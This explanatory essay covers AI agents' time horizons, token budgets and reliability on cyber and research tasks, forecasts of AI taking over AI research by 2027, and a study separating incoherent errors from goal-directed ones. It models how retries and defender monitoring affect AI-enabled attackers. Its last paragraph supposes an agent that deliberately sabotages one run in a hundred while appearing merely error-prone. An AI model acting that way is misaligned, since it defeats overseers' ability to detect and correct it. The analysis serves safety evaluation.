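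A task sixty times as long takes a thousand times as many tokens, so token use grows roughly as the time a human needs to the power 1.7. A budget 20 times larger should therefore let a model complete tasks about six times as long. AISI's measurements agree fairly well. Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened one model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to four hours, and that of the leading models as a group from about two hours to 14.

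AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase, between five and six points per doubling, could be enough to change a decision about the model's safety. Extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code. On a medical benchmark, all the models stopped improving within the standard budget.

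AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it calculates time horizons, because they otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate one. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon on cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more, and both models completed nearly all of them. As AISI acknowledges, the tasks are too short to determine how sharply reliability would fall on longer ones, so we don't know whether these models have a cliff at 20 hours, at 200, or not at all.

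### One success in many attempts

A company that delegates work cares about pass^k, the chance that every attempt succeeds. For an attacker, pass@k is often enough. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

This matters most when attempts are cheap and success is obvious, as when a program either gains access to a system or doesn't. In AISI's study of token budgets, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 300 runs would cost about $3,000. Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 per run and a 1% success rate, the cost per success is $1,000. A larger budget per run lowers this figure at first, then raises it once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

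Retries help less when there is a cliff. For 300 attempts to have a 50% chance of at least one success, each attempt needs a 0.23% chance of succeeding. With a constant hazard rate, a model has that chance on tasks about nine times as long as its 50% horizon. If the hazard rate grows in proportion to length, it has that chance on tasks only about three times as long, and if the model has a fixed breaking point, retries don't help. A steep curve therefore offers some protection against persistent attackers, at least until the horizon grows.

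Detection changes the calculation more. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed one exposes the attacker and ends the campaign. The attacker eventually succeeds with probability

s / (s + (1 − s)d)

If defenders have a 5% chance of stopping the attacker after each failed attempt, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has only a 17% chance of ever succeeding, while one with a 60% success rate has a 97% chance. Good monitoring is therefore effective against unreliable agents but much less so against reliable ones. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so its results can't show how much monitoring would help.

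Retrying also doesn't work when each attempt is slow or expensive. If an attempt needs a week of laboratory work, 300 attempts take almost six years. Nor does it work if every attempt on a target has the same outcome. Suppose the 1% success rate is an average over targets, and the agent can always break into one target in a hundred but never into the others. Then 300 attempts on one target have only a 1% chance of success. But an attacker who doesn't care which target they break into can try 300 different ones, and again has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

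So far, the harm has lagged behind the test results. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been releasing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Developers' safeguards and limits on access may be part of the reason. The article also quotes a British official who expects AI-enabled attacks to increase.

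### What do safety frameworks measure?

AI developers publish frameworks that tie stricter safeguards to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sorts many of its evaluations by whether they bear on "High" or "Critical" capability. Neither level is defined as a task length that a model must complete at a given success rate.

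Anthropic's threshold for AI research doesn't use task length or reliability either. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that under the policy in force since July, Anthropic reaches the threshold when capabilities are progressing, or are about to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

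Measuring the pace of progress avoids having to guess which time horizon would be dangerous, but such measurements are hard for outsiders to check. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

A misuse threshold is ambiguous if it doesn't include a level of reliability. For example, it is unclear whether a model that completes an attack once in a hundred attempts meets the threshold. To remove the ambiguity, a framework would have to specify the task, the token budget, the number of attempts and the required success rate.

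Testing such a threshold could be expensive. Ten failures in a row rule out only success rates above 26%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299. Those runs would cost about $3,000 at $10 each, or about $128,000 at $429 each, the median cost of a GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy according to Zorz.

### The dispute over 2027

The best-known forecasts based on time horizons come from the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group considered that the most likely year at the time, although their median estimates were somewhat later. They then built a model that used METR's trend to predict when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

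*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was faster growth in measured horizons. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, now thought the milestone required an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. With a doubling time of four months, the shorter required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months, and no measurement determines whether one year or three is right.

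The group acknowledged this weakness in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it's unclear which time horizon the milestone corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

The forecast changed again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI's effect on the pace of research is five months ahead of the original scenario. All of the group's forecasters now think that AI systems good enough at research to replace the best human team will probably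 arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. But on other measures, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress at 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, and later at about 75%.

Naam argues that such forecasts are contradicted by data from inside OpenAI and Google, where 80% horizons were 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than benchmarks implied. Naam also extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

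Naam responds to three objections. The first is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. Error from the index could explain some of the gap, but to explain all of it at OpenAI, the estimated horizons would have to be 33 times too long.

The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, while the AI Futures Project's November forecast relies on METR's study of Anthropic. The two sides are largely describing different companies, and most of the evidence needed to compare those companies is secret.

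Third, some of the tasks in the company data may be impossible, which could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would shorten its 80% horizon by a factor of 3.7 under a constant hazard rate. If 19% were impossible, the factor would be 18, and at 20% the horizon would be zero. Even with 19% impossible, the 50% horizon would shorten by a factor of only 1.4, so comparing benchmarks with company data at 50% success would be a fairer test.

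Agents with a short 80% horizon can still speed up research. People at these companies can check an agent's work, retry failures and break up long jobs, so even agents that often fail when working alone may save them a lot of time. Naam's figures are strong evidence against the idea that current agents can do days of ordinary research unsupervised, but weaker evidence against METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

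### Inconsistent failures or a wrong goal?

The danger from a long task that goes wrong depends on how it goes wrong. An agent might blunder in a different way each time, or it might steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common by running models many times on the same questions, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

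error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when the model always picks the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, this share has a simple meaning. If the agent passes with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, which splits into a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Over a set of tasks, the incoherence is

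Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

Incoherence is the chance that, after a randomly chosen failure, a second attempt at the same task succeeds. When it is high, retries often work, both for a company repeating a failed job and for an attacker.

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on tasks that included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions designed to reveal unsafe attitudes. In every setting, the models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also tend to take longer, so Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question into shorter and longer halves. The longer runs were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

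Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than those of smaller models on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Combining several answers and allowing more reasoning each reduced incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long, difficult tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this for ordinary mistakes by models from 2025, but their incoherence measure is a poor test for bad intentions. An agent that can never fix a certain bug has an incoherence of zero on that task, even if it is trying to do what the user wants. An agent that deliberately sabotaged one run in a hundred and did perfect work in the rest would have an incoherence of 99%.
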